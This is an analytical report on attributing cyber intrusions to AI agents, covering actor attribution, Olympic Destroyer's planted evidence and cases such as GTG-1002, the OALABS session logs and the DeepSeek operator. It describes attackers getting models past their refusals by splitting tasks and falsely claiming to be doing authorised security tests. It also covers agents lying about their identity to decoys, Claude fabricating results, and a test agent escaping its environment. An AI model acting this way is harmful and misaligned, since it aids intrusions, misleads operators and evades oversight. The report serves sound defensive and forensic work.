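# Attributing Security Incidents to AI: Evidence and Confidence

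## What it means to attribute an incident to AI

AI attribution is a judgement about what part artificial intelligence (AI) played in a security incident. It is separate from actor attribution, the older task of working out which person, group or state was responsible, and an investigator can succeed at either one without the other. For example, a company may have good evidence that a language model issued the commands on its servers but not know who set the model to work, while a prosecutor may know who the culprit is but be unable to tell whether that person used AI.

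The two judgements, what an AI did and who was behind it, often appear together. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations in which Claude agents did much of the work with minimal human involvement. Anthropic also attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to an actor with likely links to China. Evidence of what Claude did cannot by itself establish who held the accounts, and a mistake about one would not invalidate the other.

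### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when an attacker first exploits it. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and what the intruder does afterwards, such as looking around, collecting passwords, moving to other machines, and copying or destroying data. Malware is software written to do harm. An artefact is anything the attack leaves behind, such as a script, a comment in code or a configuration file.

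A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including working computer code, in reply to a user's input. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) traces this design to a method called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly reasons in writing, uses a tool and reads the tool's output. An ordinary attack script instead follows steps that its author fixed beforehand.

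The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "harness" and explains that it processes each tool's output before the model reads it, and controls whether slow commands get cut off and whether several commands run at once. Investigators can therefore find different traces from the same model when it runs in different frameworks.

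The available evidence also depends on where the model runs. If a company hosts the model, it may have provider records, which are logs of prompts, outputs and accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no provider with a record of its use. Without provider records, the remaining evidence is the agent's own session log, a file of its prompts, actions and results, if investigators can obtain it.

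### Five claims inside "AI did it"

The sentence "AI did it" can carry at least five claims. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI found the flaw | Records of the search itself; the date on which the flaw became public |
| AI wrote the exploit or malware | The code, earlier drafts of it, the prompts that produced it |
| AI chose and ran the steps | The order and timing of actions in the victim's logs; the agent's session log |
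| A particular model was used | Provider records, configuration files, a model's characteristic writing and behaviour |
| A particular person or organisation directed it | Accounts, payments, servers, choice of targets, intelligence from outside the network |

Splitting the claim this way has a precedent in actor attribution. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the person pressing the keys and to the adversary ultimately responsible, and holds that the right one depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. The right kind of AI attribution also depends on the decision. A software maker worried that its flaws have become easy to find needs to know whether AI was used to find them. A provider deciding whether to close an account needs to know whether its model took part, and a court needs to know which person was responsible.

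Pasquini and colleagues similarly distinguish who is behind an attack from what carries it out. They built honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so defenders can watch them, and put a few on the internet. In one real attack attempt, a decoy identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own framework. The attacker remained anonymous, since anyone can use that model and framework.

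### Three degrees of involvement

An attack is AI-assisted when AI helps a human attacker, for example by explaining an error message or drafting a script that the attacker then runs. It is semi-autonomous when AI runs parts of the attack under human direction, and autonomous when AI runs the attack without a human choosing the steps.

These degrees of autonomy describe how the attack proceeded, so they apply mainly to the claim that AI chose and ran the steps. An attack is still autonomous if a person picks the target, states the goal and then takes no further part, so calling it autonomous does not mean that nobody is responsible. The degree can also change during an incident, so a single label will often be wrong for part of it.

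### An invented intrusion

Suppose a freight company runs a file-transfer server. In March a human researcher reports a flaw in the server software, the maker publishes a fix, and the company puts off installing it. In April a criminal gives the published description of the flaw to a commercial language model and gets back a working exploit. She uses it to break in, then tells an agent running an open-weight model on a rented machine to find the customer database. The agent fails to open the database, tries an old backup instead, and finds the records there. She looks at a sample and tells the agent to copy the rest.

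AI wrote the exploit for this flaw but did not find the flaw itself. AI also chose and ran the steps after the break-in, but only semi-autonomously, because the criminal set the goal and approved the theft. The attack used two models, so a report that named only one would be right about half the attack. Suppose the company's investigators attribute the attack to a known extortion gang because the agent used the same free tools as the gang. The criminal works alone, so the actor attribution is false, even if the finding about the agent is sound.

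The investigators can show only part of what happened. They have the server's logs and perhaps a copy of the exploit, but only the commercial provider has the prompt that produced the exploit, and the agent's session log is only on the rented machine. In an honest report, they would state firmly that the flaw was public before the attack, say more cautiously that an agent ran the later steps, and not name the model.

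### How investigators attribute attacks to people

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) sorts the questions of actor attribution into three layers. Technical questions concern how the intrusion worked, including the way in, the code and the servers behind it. Operational questions concern what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. Strategic questions concern who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, because a log can record how an intruder got in but seldom reveals a motive. Analysts move back and forth between the layers, and those Rid and Buchanan consulted were all sceptical of linear checklists.

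Attribution usually starts from indicators of compromise, which are technical details that let others recognise the same attack. These may be single items such as a network address, computed values such as a file's fingerprint, or patterns of behaviour. Analysts then look for overlap with earlier incidents. An overlap is stronger evidence when the shared element is rare, and code that many attackers use does little to link two incidents. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available.

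Some familiar clues are easy to fake. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they pointed to activity that matched business hours in Shanghai, including a lunch break. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators rely widely on such patterns, although an attacker could imitate them. The same is true of traces of language in malware. More convincing evidence tends to come from an operator's mistake or from outside the victim's network. The MOONLIGHT MAZE intrusions into US government systems came to light in 1998. Officials traced them to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only by also using intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings.

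At the operational layer, analysts turn this material into competing hypotheses and test each against the evidence. Some firms have formalized this procedure. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, assigns activity to a cluster, a temporary group or a formally named actor. Virus Bulletin's *From clusters to actors* outlines the method, in which Unit 42 scores the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of each piece of evidence. This is sensible because a reliable source can pass on a doubtful clue. Rid and Buchanan also ask analysts to express their conclusions in words of estimated probability, and governments now have official scales of likelihood and confidence for this purpose.

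### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went offline, so visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. Within a few days, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, research teams had found features in the malware they recognized from groups with alleged ties to China, Russia and North Korea.

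Talos, the threat research team of the networking company Cisco, considered several possible culprits. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled one in bank-theft malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and it erased large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program. Both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them. Another firm, Intezer Labs, found an 18.5% code overlap with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was derived from Mimikatz, which is free to download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. The malware also had similarities to NotPetya, the destructive malware of June 2017. Talos concluded that it could not make an unambiguous attribution from the available evidence.

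Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, writing on Securelist, found that someone had copied a hidden build record from Lazarus malware into the file-erasing part of Olympic Destroyer, making the two appear to come from the same developers. The record, called the Rich header, is a small block of data that Microsoft's development tools write into the programs they produce, listing the tools and components used. The two headers were identical, but the one in Olympic Destroyer did not match the program it was in. It described a program made with Visual Studio 6, a version from the 1990s, yet the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist at that time and began with a start-up routine that only the 2010 version produces.

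A second copy of the eraser supported this reading. Its time stamp, if genuine, dates it to shortly after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels, and its header matched its contents. Kaspersky believes the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

Exposing the forgery partly cleared Lazarus but no one else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still left the true author an open question, though it noted some habits in common with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attack to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and added that the unit had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers. It rated the GRU's responsibility as almost certain, a probability of 95% or more, and separately stated high confidence in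 that assessment. On the same day, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) accused two of the unit's officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The department presumes the defendants innocent until a court finds otherwise.

Both governments also hold the unit responsible for NotPetya. If they are right, the resemblance to NotPetya was a true lead, but nothing in the malware distinguished it from the false leads on Talos's list. The key-generating function is more troubling, because it suggests that a feature analysts have seen in only one group's malware may still turn up in another's.

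### What carries over to AI attribution

Most of the same discipline applies to investigating AI's role. Investigators should keep technical findings separate from conclusions about responsibility, test several explanations against the same evidence, and discount whatever many attackers share. Kaspersky's way of testing the Rich header is especially useful because an agent can also misstate its identity. Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name when a decoy asked what they were. The agents did so in 92% of runs, but the researchers' classifier still identified the right model in 77% of those runs from the way the agent wrote. A declared name therefore has some value as evidence once it has passed a check against another kind of evidence.

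Identifying attackers by their technique works poorly when they use AI agents. The method relies on people developing routines and keeping to them, but many attackers can share an agent, and some of the routine then comes from the agent. Conscia argues that two unrelated attackers using the same agent could leave very similar records, while one attacker's records could differ between victims because the agent takes different routes.

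In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the documented profiles of five state-linked groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and set them against AI defenders in two simulated networks, 20 times in all. The agents began with the same kinds of action whatever their profile. Differences appeared only later in the attack, and only in the simulated company network, where the agents got far enough to show any. In that network, 55% to 80% of the observed techniques were on the official list for the group whose profile the agent had been given. The researchers conclude that attribution by technique is breaking down, since anyone with such an agent could pass for a state.

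The experiment supports the first half of that claim better than the second. All the attackers ran on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and starting position, which would make their behaviour uniform almost by design. The overlap with the official lists is also limited, since the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques on each group's list that the networks allowed. Comparing lists is also a weaker test than asking experienced analysts to name the group. Still, the experiment implies that similar behaviour in two incidents is poor evidence of a common attacker when both may have used the same agent, though it may be better evidence of a common tool.

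Conscia points out that the choice of victim and of what to steal still reflects a human aim. These clues therefore help identify who directed the attack, but hardly help determine whether AI ran it. Actor attribution also assumes there is an actor to name, while in AI attribution the correct answer may be that no AI was involved.

### The rival explanations

Before accepting that AI chose and ran the steps, an investigator has to consider three other ways in which the same traces could arise.

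One rival explanation is a skilled human with scripts. Experienced intruders prepare their commands in advance, so a log can contain bursts of commands far faster than anyone types, with sensible changes of direction in between, where the person read the results and picked another script. This explanation is the hardest to exclude because it combines machine speed with human judgement. The attack may also count as AI-assisted if a model wrote the scripts, and the victim's server log may look the same whether a model or a person wrote them.

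An ordinary automated scanner tries a fixed list of known weaknesses against one address after another, so an attack can be fast and high-volume without any intelligence behind it. Balassone and colleagues similarly describe older attack-simulation tools as carrying out set procedures without adapting to the defender. Adaptation to an unexpected result is therefore stronger evidence of AI than volume is. However, a lack of adaptation does not rule AI out. In the better-defended of the two simulated networks, the agents ran out of promising routes and fell into repetitive scanning, and an observer who saw only that stretch could easily have mistaken them for a scanner.

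The remaining alternative explanation is an authorised security test, in which an organisation pays specialists or assigns its own staff to attack its systems, often without telling the people who watch the logs. In that case, every claim about AI may be true even if there is no hostile attacker. Investigators can usually find out by asking who had permission to test, on which systems, on which days and from which addresses. The permission has to cover the system that was actually entered. McKerchar recounts in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the intruder at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned out to be OpenAI's own test agent. It had broken out of the research environment where the test was supposed to stay, so this was a real intrusion with no hostile actor behind it.

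## Records that show a model in use

Direct evidence of AI use is a record that a model, or the software around it, produced while running. Investigators should look for it first, because it can settle questions that they could otherwise answer only by inference from an attacker's speed or style. The company that hosts the model holds some of these records, and others are on machines that attackers lose control of. Some malware calls a model while running, and anyone with a copy of the malware can read the prompt inside it.

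### What provider records contain

When a model works as an agent, its replies in the provider's records include the commands it chose, and the prompts that follow usually include the results. The provider can therefore often follow an intrusion step by step without access to the victim's network.

A provider cannot see what the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. It can see which account was used, but not who used it. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), which catalogues the files that coding agents leave on a computer, notes that some of these files hold access tokens, and that a valid token may let someone else impersonate the user. The provider would then record the attacker's activity accurately, but under the wrong person's name.

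### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case that rests on provider records is the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which calls the group responsible GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 through the attackers' sustained use of Claude and investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

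The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software. The framework split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested an exploit. A person decided whether to use it. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved using stolen passwords to go further into the network and made the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another,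 involving a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic concluded that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign involved thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic also took the large disparity between the data going into Claude and the text coming out as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

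SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary written within a day of publication, quotes a rate of "thousands of requests per second", which is hundreds of times faster than the rate in Anthropic's full report. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing each command, but a script can also reach it, so speed is a surprisingly weak argument for a company that has the prompts and replies. A count of the actions Claude took between human messages would have been more convincing.

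Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and an investigator who reads the records later needs to check them too. An agent's statement that it broke into a system is evidence that it tried, but the victim's logs are much better evidence of whether it succeeded.

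### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who made this objection and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders can already detect them. The Stack quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that the report did not name the attackers' tools or the kind of information they stole, and contained little that outsiders could verify. The Stack also contrasts Anthropic's report with one that did include indicators, which the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China.

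Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This answers part of the complaint, since those recipients could search their own networks, but it does not help organisations that did not receive the indicators. Outsiders would need to see the sessions to test the claim about AI. Indicators would have done little to test it, because a network address looks the same whether a person or a model sent the command.

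The lack of an outside check is therefore the more serious objection. Mike Bell, the founder of Suzu Labs, said in SC Media that a disclosure of this size usually comes with statements from victims, support from a government and analysis by independent researchers. Their absence on the first day means little, as Bell accepted, but Anthropic held the evidence, interpreted it and published the conclusion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. A commercial motive is a good reason to let outsiders read the records, although it does not make them false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI later did this for the Hugging Face intrusion, letting outside researchers work on its premises for six days.

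Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but questioned how much the AI had contributed. In her view, outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. Klein's answers made the campaign sound less autonomous than the headline figure did. He said people built the framework, which was the hardest part. Claude also had to wait for a human review before moving from one stage to the next. The team estimated the work would have taken about ten people without AI. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", which makes it semi-autonomous by the definitions used here.

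The link to China is a separate question. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and working hours of nine to six, with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely watched American model.

### What a percentage of autonomy measures

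Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" to the AI and 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" to the humans. These percentages have different denominators, so they may not come from a single calculation, even though they look complementary.

A hypothetical attack shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent takes 900 of the 1,000 actions in an attack. The human operator takes the other 100, which include all 20 decisions to proceed, such as the decision to use an exploit or copy a database. Of the agent's actions, 600 are connection attempts by a scanner that it started with a single command. The agent works for 19 hours, and the operator works for one, after spending 80 hours building the framework.

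| What the analyst counts | Agent | Operator | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual actions | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Actions, with the scan counted once | 301 | 100 | 75% |
| Hours of work during the attack | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Hours of work, including building the framework | 19 | 81 | 19% |
| Decisions to proceed | 0 | 20 | 0% |

A report could accurately give any of the five shares. The share of actions or hours helps a defender judge how fast the attack could move, while the shares of the framework and the decisions help show whether it could have happened without a skilled person. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the human share of the combined working time is between about 1% and 14%, but this excludes the building work that Klein called the hardest part.

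A percentage is useful only if investigators state what they counted and over what period. A list of the important decisions and who made each one is usually more informative. If the records allow it, investigators can also give the average number of agent actions per human decision, which is 45 in the invented attack.

Permission given in advance makes approvals harder to count. In one case from a study of files from attackers' machines, Cisco Talos found a settings file that let the agent run commands matching 121 patterns without asking. Someone had accepted those commands once, before the attack. An analyst who looks only for approvals during the attack would miss that decision.

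### Session logs from an attacker's machine

Session logs can be more useful than a provider's summary for answering Easterly's questions, because they contain both the human's instructions and the agent's actions. The largest published set comes from the research group OALABS. Its *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, describes how an attacker took over a server belonging to a friend of the group and used it to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine.

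The directory held more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, and the models' written reasoning and refusals. OALABS also found logs of breaches at 14 or more companies and tools that the agents had written.

These sessions show clearly who did what. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often typed something as vague as "recon this", and Claude then researched the exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tested the access and collected data. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* says Codex had a smaller part, mostly research, reviewing reports and checking suspicious processes on the attacker's own machines. The attacks were semi-autonomous because the attacker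 chose the targets and goals, but the agent supplied most of the skill.

The logs alone do not show who was typing. The attacker had copied the Claude installation, including its history, from a software developer who had used it for months to build websites. The developer's machine was first broken into on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February the attacker copied the whole server to another host. OALABS Research found that both people had used the same installation, and could separate their sessions only by putting them in date order and reading what each one was about. An investigator who treated all the sessions as one person's work would have blamed the developer for the attacks. A provider could make the same mistake if the attacker was still signed in to the developer's account.

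In this case the logs also helped identify the attacker. He asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it, and later confirmed his home network address while checking one of his own machines for a break-in. Investigators can seldom expect to identify both the attacker and the use of AI from the same files.

The prompts also need careful reading because the attacker described his requests as part of an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude refused only nine times and Codex once. The logs therefore contain many claims that the work was authorised, all made by the attacker, who had the most reason to lie. Only the owners of the target systems can confirm whether they agreed to a test.

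A log can also leave out what happened after the model was used. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, but Help Net Security notes that the logs don't confirm that the attacker sold any of it. Cisco Talos had the same problem with a bulk-mail operator, whose logs showed AI drafting a series of campaign emails but not whether anyone had sent them.

### Agent instructions and exposed servers

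Sometimes investigators recover the agent's instructions but no conversation. One of the operators that Cisco Talos studied, probably a French speaker, left behind a file of standing instructions for a coding agent, along with the resulting tools, logs and stolen files. In the file, the operator told the agent to start several research agents before writing code for any new service. Together with the output, such a file is strong evidence that the operator used an agent, but it cannot show which commands the agent chose or how often the operator corrected it.

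In September 2026, Google described a credential theft that also involved agent instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up an attack framework there. The framework consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and agent instructions, with playbooks for scanning and collecting passwords. Techzine names two of the files, AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md. The framework stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing its own errors and changing network addresses without an operator.

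The attacker was inside the cloud systems before setting up the framework, so the framework's instructions don't show that AI carried out the first break-in. Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. It evidently did not count this case as one, although much of the work ran unattended.

Two months later, Google said this had changed. Its November report describes a system its researchers named exploit_agent. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) says they found it running on an attacker's exposed staging server, a machine used to prepare attacks and store what they obtain. The system used several agents and a mix of commercial and locally hosted models. It watched widely used software for security fixes, compared the code before and after each fix to identify the flaw, then wrote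 an exploit and launched it.

This is better evidence than a set of instructions, because the researchers found the system in use. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that the server held data from victims, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The code had comments in Russian, and one file had instructions for where to enter the keys for the models. A person therefore set up the system, but the attack could still have been autonomous. Google did not name a group or state.

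How much of the attack can be called autonomous depends on which steps the evidence covers. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but Otto's headline and opening extend this to the whole intrusion. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that maintain access to a web server. Finding those scripts beside exploit_agent does not show that the agents ran them. An investigator would want session logs or matching entries in a victim's records before attributing those later steps to AI.

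### Malware that calls a model

PROMPTSPY is Android malware that uses a model to choose its next action. The security firm ESET identified it first, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analysed it in May. The program contains a fixed prompt and the name of a Google model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It sends the model a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. The model returns an action and a screen position, and the malware taps or swipes there. Earlier reports had described one use of this, keeping the malware in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would continue running.

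The program itself is about the most direct evidence possible of how the attack was designed. Anyone with a copy can see that it depends on a model, which model it calls and what prompts it sends. They can also see that the model selects where to tap, while a separate part of the program supplies the goal. Because of this separation, Google's analysts think the makers intended the program for several uses.

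A copy of the program cannot show what happened on a particular phone, so investigators need the phone itself or the provider's records of the program's calls to the model. Google was well placed in this case because it also runs the model, and it disabled the assets connected with the malware. A built-in prompt does not mean that AI wrote the malware, because a person can also write a program that calls a model.

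### The DeepSeek operator

In a case from July 2026, one attacker used both an AI agent and manual methods, and only the manual attacks worked. Unit 42 traced the activity to a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a DeepSeek model in an open-source agent framework called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through Telegram. The agent exposed the operation when it responded to one of those messages by starting a file server in the operator's home directory, which put session logs, target lists, keys and exploit scripts on the open internet.

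In one recovered session, from 7 May, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building automated workflows, and searched 84 installations. One was vulnerable, but it lacked the settings that the exploit needed. The agent judged Langflow a poor target, compared ten product families and moved to a similar tool, n8n. From 25,209 installations in China, it sampled about 100 and probed about 40. Three ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a form that was open without a login, and the agent had found none by the end of the recovered session.

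| Target software | Who ran the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | Failed |
| n8n | Agent | Failed |
| Citrix NetScaler | Operator | Took data from three organisations |
| Marimo notebooks | Operator | Ran commands on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat | Operator | Tried to gain remote control of nine servers |
| Windows VPN service | Operator | Tried to gain remote control of three systems |
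| PAN-OS | Nobody | Copied non-working code and never ran it |

A single label for this campaign would be misleading. "Autonomous" describes the session with Langflow and n8n, where Unit 42 recovered no human input after the first task, but all 14 confirmed compromises came from the operator's manual work. Some accounts confuse the two. In the OECD's incident database, the AI-generated summary in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* credits the AI-driven attacks with stealing data, while the explanation below it states that they failed and that the manual ones succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* similarly opens by saying that the attacker used language models to compromise systems.

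"Manual" also needs care, because it describes who ran an attack but not who wrote the code. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders in which he developed exploits, and Unit 42 found it notable that these matched the successful campaigns. It could not check further, because the operator had limited what Codex stored and no conversations survived on the server. OpenAI's records showed that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and had disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. These findings don't show whether Codex answered other requests. It is fair to conclude that a person ran the successful attacks and that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether AI helped prepare them.

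The record of failures is also incomplete. The operator deleted a file listing an unknown number of other targets before Unit 42 saw the server. The evidence indicates that the AI-run attacks in the recovered session failed, but it cannot rule out a success elsewhere.

### Which attackers appear in the records

How each case came to light matters if an investigator wants to use cases like these to judge how common AI involvement is in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account could be in the study only if an attacker used it to access Claude, Anthropic noticed and banned it, and the records had enough detail for the matching.

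Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Attackers may rarely want AI for that stage, or they may do it by hand, with another company's model, or in ways that Anthropic does not catch. The data are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

The study also found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers see a real shift towards work inside victims' networks, but accept that better detection may have contributed. A hypothetical example shows how better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model in each half-year and 400 of them are higher-risk. If the provider bans 100 of those 400 and 200 of the other 600, higher-risk accounts make up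 33% of its bans. If it then gets better at detecting higher-risk accounts and bans 250 of them, while still banning 200 of the others, the figure rises to 56%, even though the true share is still 40%. The study's risk scores also draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier could change both which accounts enter the study and how risky they look.

The 832 accounts are good evidence that attackers use Claude for particular tasks. They are a poor base rate for intrusions where AI use is still unknown, because every account in the study involved AI use. Anthropic can see only how attackers use Claude, so its records don't support its suggestion that GTG-1002 probably reflects how they use other leading models.

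Counting techniques can also hide the most important cases. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attackers' framework linked the techniques, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

Material from attackers' machines has a different bias, towards people who made mistakes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study had exposed their files online by accident. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026), an account of an AI-assisted operation with more than 900 confirmed compromises, also depended on an exposed server. Agents may add to the bias by leaving more evidence than people do. Unit 42 points out that the DeepSeek operator's agent produced evidence that manual work would not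 have, so a recovered folder can make AI's part in a campaign look larger than it was.

Attackers who run open-weight models on machines that nobody recovers appear in neither kind of record. According to SiliconANGLE, Google has seen signs that a group with alleged links to China installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no commercial provider could monitor its prompts. The only session log may be on the victim's own servers, and it will survive only if the victim copies the machine before wiping it.

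## Speed, volume and adaptation in the attacker's actions

Most victims rely on their own logs because they have no prompts, session logs or provider records. Their logs usually record the time, source address and result of each login, command or web request. An investigator can use them to assess how long the attacker waited between actions, how many actions there were and how widely they ranged, and whether each action was a sensible response to the last result.

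### What each measurement can rule out

The time between actions is the easiest signal to measure. A person needs several seconds to read a result and type even a short command, so a long run of commands less than a second apart can't have been typed by hand. A script could still have sent them, since a script could match even the request rates of the GTG-1002 campaign.

The number of actions adds little evidence of AI, because a scanner can perform more actions in minutes than the 17,600 logged in Docker's *17,600 Actions*. The range of systems an attacker moves through is more useful because it helps rule out a scanner. An intruder who moves from a web application to a cloud account and then to a database has to use what each system returns, which an ordinary scanner does not do. Skilled people also do this, so it hardly helps distinguish AI from a human attacker.

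Judging the attacker's responses takes more work, because the investigator has to check what followed each failed action. The attacker may have repeated the same command, moved to the next item on a list, or changed the command to address the error. A script can respond only to errors its author foresaw. A person can respond to almost any error but needs time to read it and write something new, which an agent can do within seconds. A series of quick, fitting responses to results that nobody could have predicted is therefore better evidence of an agent than speed or adaptation alone.

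Suppose the freight company from the earlier example finds three sessions on its server, each with 60 commands.

| | Even and very fast | Bursts and pauses | Even but slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.2 seconds apart | Three bursts of 20, about five minutes apart | 5 to 15 seconds apart |
| Total time | 12 seconds | About 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| After an error | Continues down the same list | The next burst uses another method | The next command corrects the error |
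| Best explanation | Scanner or fixed script | Person with prepared scripts | Agent |

The fastest session is the least likely to involve an agent, because a model needs time to produce each command. The two longer sessions have the same total and average rate, and the attacker adapts in both, but sooner in one than in the other. Five minutes is long enough for a person to read the results and pick another script. A new and fitting command every ten seconds for ten minutes is hard to explain without a model.

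Real logs may mix several of an attacker's simultaneous sessions, which the investigator has to separate before measuring the time between actions. One log line may contain ten checks, which an analyst could count as one action or as ten. A person who pastes commands from a chatbot will be slower than an agent but will adapt just as well. That attack is AI-assisted, not autonomous.

### Sysdig's intrusion of 10 May 2026

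*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig, a cloud security company, attributes to an AI agent based almost entirely on the attacker's recorded actions. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a web browser, and collected two sets of cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used these to fetch a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets, logged in to a gateway server with the key, and copied an internal database from there.

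Clark accepts that sophisticated scripts also work fast, in parallel and from many addresses, and asks instead whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack. The attacker's 12 cloud calls from 11 addresses in 22 seconds are therefore weak evidence that AI was involved. The attacker sent them through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs across Cloudflare's network, so each call could leave from a different address without anyone choosing it. Clark also describes the calls as redundant, and repeating a request takes no judgement.

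The attacker's work on the gateway took 113 seconds in eight sessions. Clark finds four signs of an agent there.

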